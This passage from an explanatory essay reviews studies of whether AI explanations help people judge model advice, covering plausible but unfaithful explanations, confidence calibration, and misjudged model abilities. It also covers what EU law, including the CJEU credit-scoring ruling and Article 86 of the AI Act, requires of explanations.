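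About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted text, either the words that had influenced the model most or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer. In some conditions the explanation covered only the recommended answer, and in others it covered the two leading answers.

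In every condition, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they averaged 88%, a difference well within chance. Explanations did not significantly improve results over confidence alone on the other two tasks either.

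The average hid two opposite effects. When the model was right, explaining its recommendation made people more likely to answer correctly. When the model was wrong about a beer review or an LSAT question, the explanation made them less likely to answer correctly. Explanations made people more likely to accept advice in general, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

The LSAT result is understandable, because the researcher could write a reasonable argument for any answer, including a wrong one. These arguments were plausible but could not be faithful, since the researcher did not know how the model had reached its answer. Replacing the automatic highlights on reviews with phrases picked by a person didn't significantly improve decisions either, so making explanations look better was not the solution.

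The confidence scores may have left little for the explanations to add. The model was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed its advice on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the usual accuracy of 82%, would get about 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. People who saw confidence scores also achieved 89%, though they may have got there in another way.

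Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the model's confidence. Participants saw reasons only for the recommended answer when confidence was high, and also for the alternative when it was low. This made people less likely to agree with the model when it was unsure, as intended, but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find the right one, and their success at this is the quantity q in the formula above.

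Participants, however, liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the changing explanations with hand-picked phrases rated the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. A company that judged its explanations by user satisfaction could easily conclude that these worked.

### When an explanation does help

Book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the model's mistakes were ones that people rarely made themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious errors and learned to rely on the model less. Participants saw the correct answer after every review, which made such learning possible. But the model got only eight of the 50 book reviews wrong, so the result could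 depend on a few texts.

The book review and apartment examples suggest that an explanation is most likely to help when it directs people to something they can check with their own knowledge. A highlighted sentence lets a reader see whether the model has ignored an unhappy ending. A warning about an odd apartment prompts a buyer to consider whether people would want three bathrooms and one bedroom. But a persuasive argument about a difficult logic question gives a person who can't solve it little to check.

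This condition is hard to meet when a network relies on patterns that people can't see, as when it identifies a patient's race from an X-ray, or when a system is much more capable than its user. In the second case, checking an explanation has to be easier than solving the problem. For example, a student can follow the steps of a mathematical proof that they could not have found themselves.

Both sets of experiments used older systems, linear regression and a text classifier called RoBERTa, and mostly studied online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Professionals who use one system for years may learn its weaknesses. On the other hand, neither system could write its own explanation in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions, as a current chatbot can.

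### Confidence in fluent answers

A chatbot usually gives its answer and explanation in one reply, written in the same assured style whether the answer is right or wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared how confident three language models were in their answers with how confident people were after reading them. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

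Two separate things can go wrong here. The first is calibration, which is whether confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If readers are 90% confident in a set of answers and 70% of them are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common measure sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the difference, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

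The other is discrimination, or whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers measure it by the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who is 70% confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated in the example above, but couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers to reject.

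In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty. They then selected the wording to match the model's confidence, so that answers with low confidence came with explanations that expressed doubt. This reduced the difference between people's calibration error and the model's for all three models, though people's error usually remained higher. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also came closer to the model's.

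This is one of the clearest cases of better communication improving people's judgement. Readers needed only a truthful signal of how likely the answer was to be right, not an understanding of how the model works. However, the researchers applied the rule to responses they had already collected, so participants did not use a system that chose its wording live. If they had, they might have learned over time how often answers that came with "I'm not sure" were right.

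The method can't give people more information than the model's confidence contains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that when models answer realistic factual questions, their confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85. At an AUC of 0.80, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about one time in five. The paper argues that earlier work concentrated on calibration, which models can do fairly well, and neglected discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

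One of its examples is a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Of 100 questions, it would answer at most about 39, with 37 right and 2 wrong. A chatbot that hedged the other answers instead of withholding them would express doubt about more correct answers than wrong ones. Users who learned that most hedged answers were right might then ignore the warnings.

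### What people infer from a correct answer

People also decide which questions to give a model. They can't test it on everything, so they judge from what they have seen. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a hard physics problem will probably expect it to solve an easy one. That would be a reasonable guess about a physicist, because people tend to learn these skills together, but a model may have learned them separately or learned only one.

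People who see what a model got right or wrong may use that to judge where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected about 19,000 examples of these judgments across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions. The judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not match the models' abilities well.

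Surprisingly, more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes were heavily penalized. To see how this can happen, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Using a model is then worthwhile only if it has a more than 90% chance of being right, because at 90% the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

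| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 1,000 questions | 600 | 800 |
| Questions people choose to give it | 100 | 500 |
| Correct on those questions | 95 | 425 |
| Wrong on those questions | 5 | 75 |
| Total points | 95 − 45 = 50 | 425 − 675 = −250 |

The stronger model does more damage than the weaker one, even though it is better overall. The weaker model's mistakes are so obvious that people use it only where it is safe. The stronger model impresses people, so they also use it on questions where they need 90% accuracy and it is right only 85% of the time.

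In terms of the earlier formula, these people have misjudged p for the questions they are asking. This is a practical consequence of the gap between human and machine concepts, since people group questions by what seems similar to them, while the model's successes and failures may follow a different grouping. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so the size of the effect may have changed. Better models may not remove the problem, though, because people may respond by trusting them with harder and riskier work.

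An explanation aimed at this problem would describe where a system tends to fail, without explaining each answer. The description would help only if people could recognise new cases that fit it. For example, people could use a warning that a system is unreliable on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, but not a warning that it is unreliable on images with a certain fine texture, because they could not recognise the texture.

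### What European law requires

Many people affected by a system never use it and learn only that a bank, employer or public office has turned them down. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation, and a dispute over a mobile phone contract led the EU's highest court to define what that explanation must contain.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her creditworthiness by computer. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case, her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the agency had not provided it, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU court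 what the agency had to disclose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise and intelligible.

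According to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a summary by the privacy-law blog datenschutz notizen, neither a detailed description of every step nor general principles alone would be enough. The information has to concern the individual case. A list of all of a spam filter's weights would therefore not meet this requirement, and neither would a general explanation of how spam filters work.

The court also dealt with secrecy, the first of Burrell's three obstacles. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny access because it would reveal a trade secret.

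The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output, so it can cover cases where a person makes the final choice.

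In practice, this right probably won't cover any systems before December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk. The amending law did not change the date of Article 86, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. However, in a 2025 working paper on the proposal, the Council of the European Union noted that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rule applies, even if Article 86 itself already does.

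Even then, the right may not cover some systems. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although organisations using systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, its practical effect is likely to be limited for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the right and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

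### Can an explanation be both intelligible and faithful?

The court's standard requires an explanation to be faithful, because it must describe what was "actually applied", and intelligible, because the customer must be able to understand it. A company can meet both requirements with a small, readable model. The two-feature apartment formula was exact, and people who saw it could predict the model's output better than anyone else. The eight-feature formula was just as faithful, but people had much more difficulty using it. A neural network with thousands of weights is far harder still to follow.

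Even for a black box, a statement like "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can meet both. The difficulty lies in choosing the statement. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 570. (All the figures are invented.)

| Change in the applicant's data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 less debt | 590 | Refused |
| Two more years at the same address | 585 | Refused |
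| Both of these | 605 | Accepted |
| A different postcode | 610 | Accepted |

The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with less debt and a longer time at her address. She would understand this and might even act on it, without learning that her postcode alone was enough to change the result. The court requires the company to say which data it used and how, which is stricter than requiring one true example, because a faithful answer would have to mention the postcode.

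The lender could not meet the standard by asking a chatbot why it had refused her, because the reasons language models give often leave out what changed their answers. The lender would have to vary the data and record the results itself. This is feasible for a table like the pneumonia data but much harder for an image or a long text. A company that had to explain decisions based on images or long texts might need to train its model differently, as Ilyas and colleagues concluded, or use another model.

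Such legal explanations may still be useful despite the disappointing results with apartments and reviews. Participants in those experiments had to spot errors among many cases they knew nothing about, and they spent around 17 seconds on a typical review. A refused applicant has one case to study, a strong reason to study it, and better knowledge of her affairs than the lender has. If the explanation lists a debt she has already paid off, she can recognise the mistake without understanding anything else about the model.
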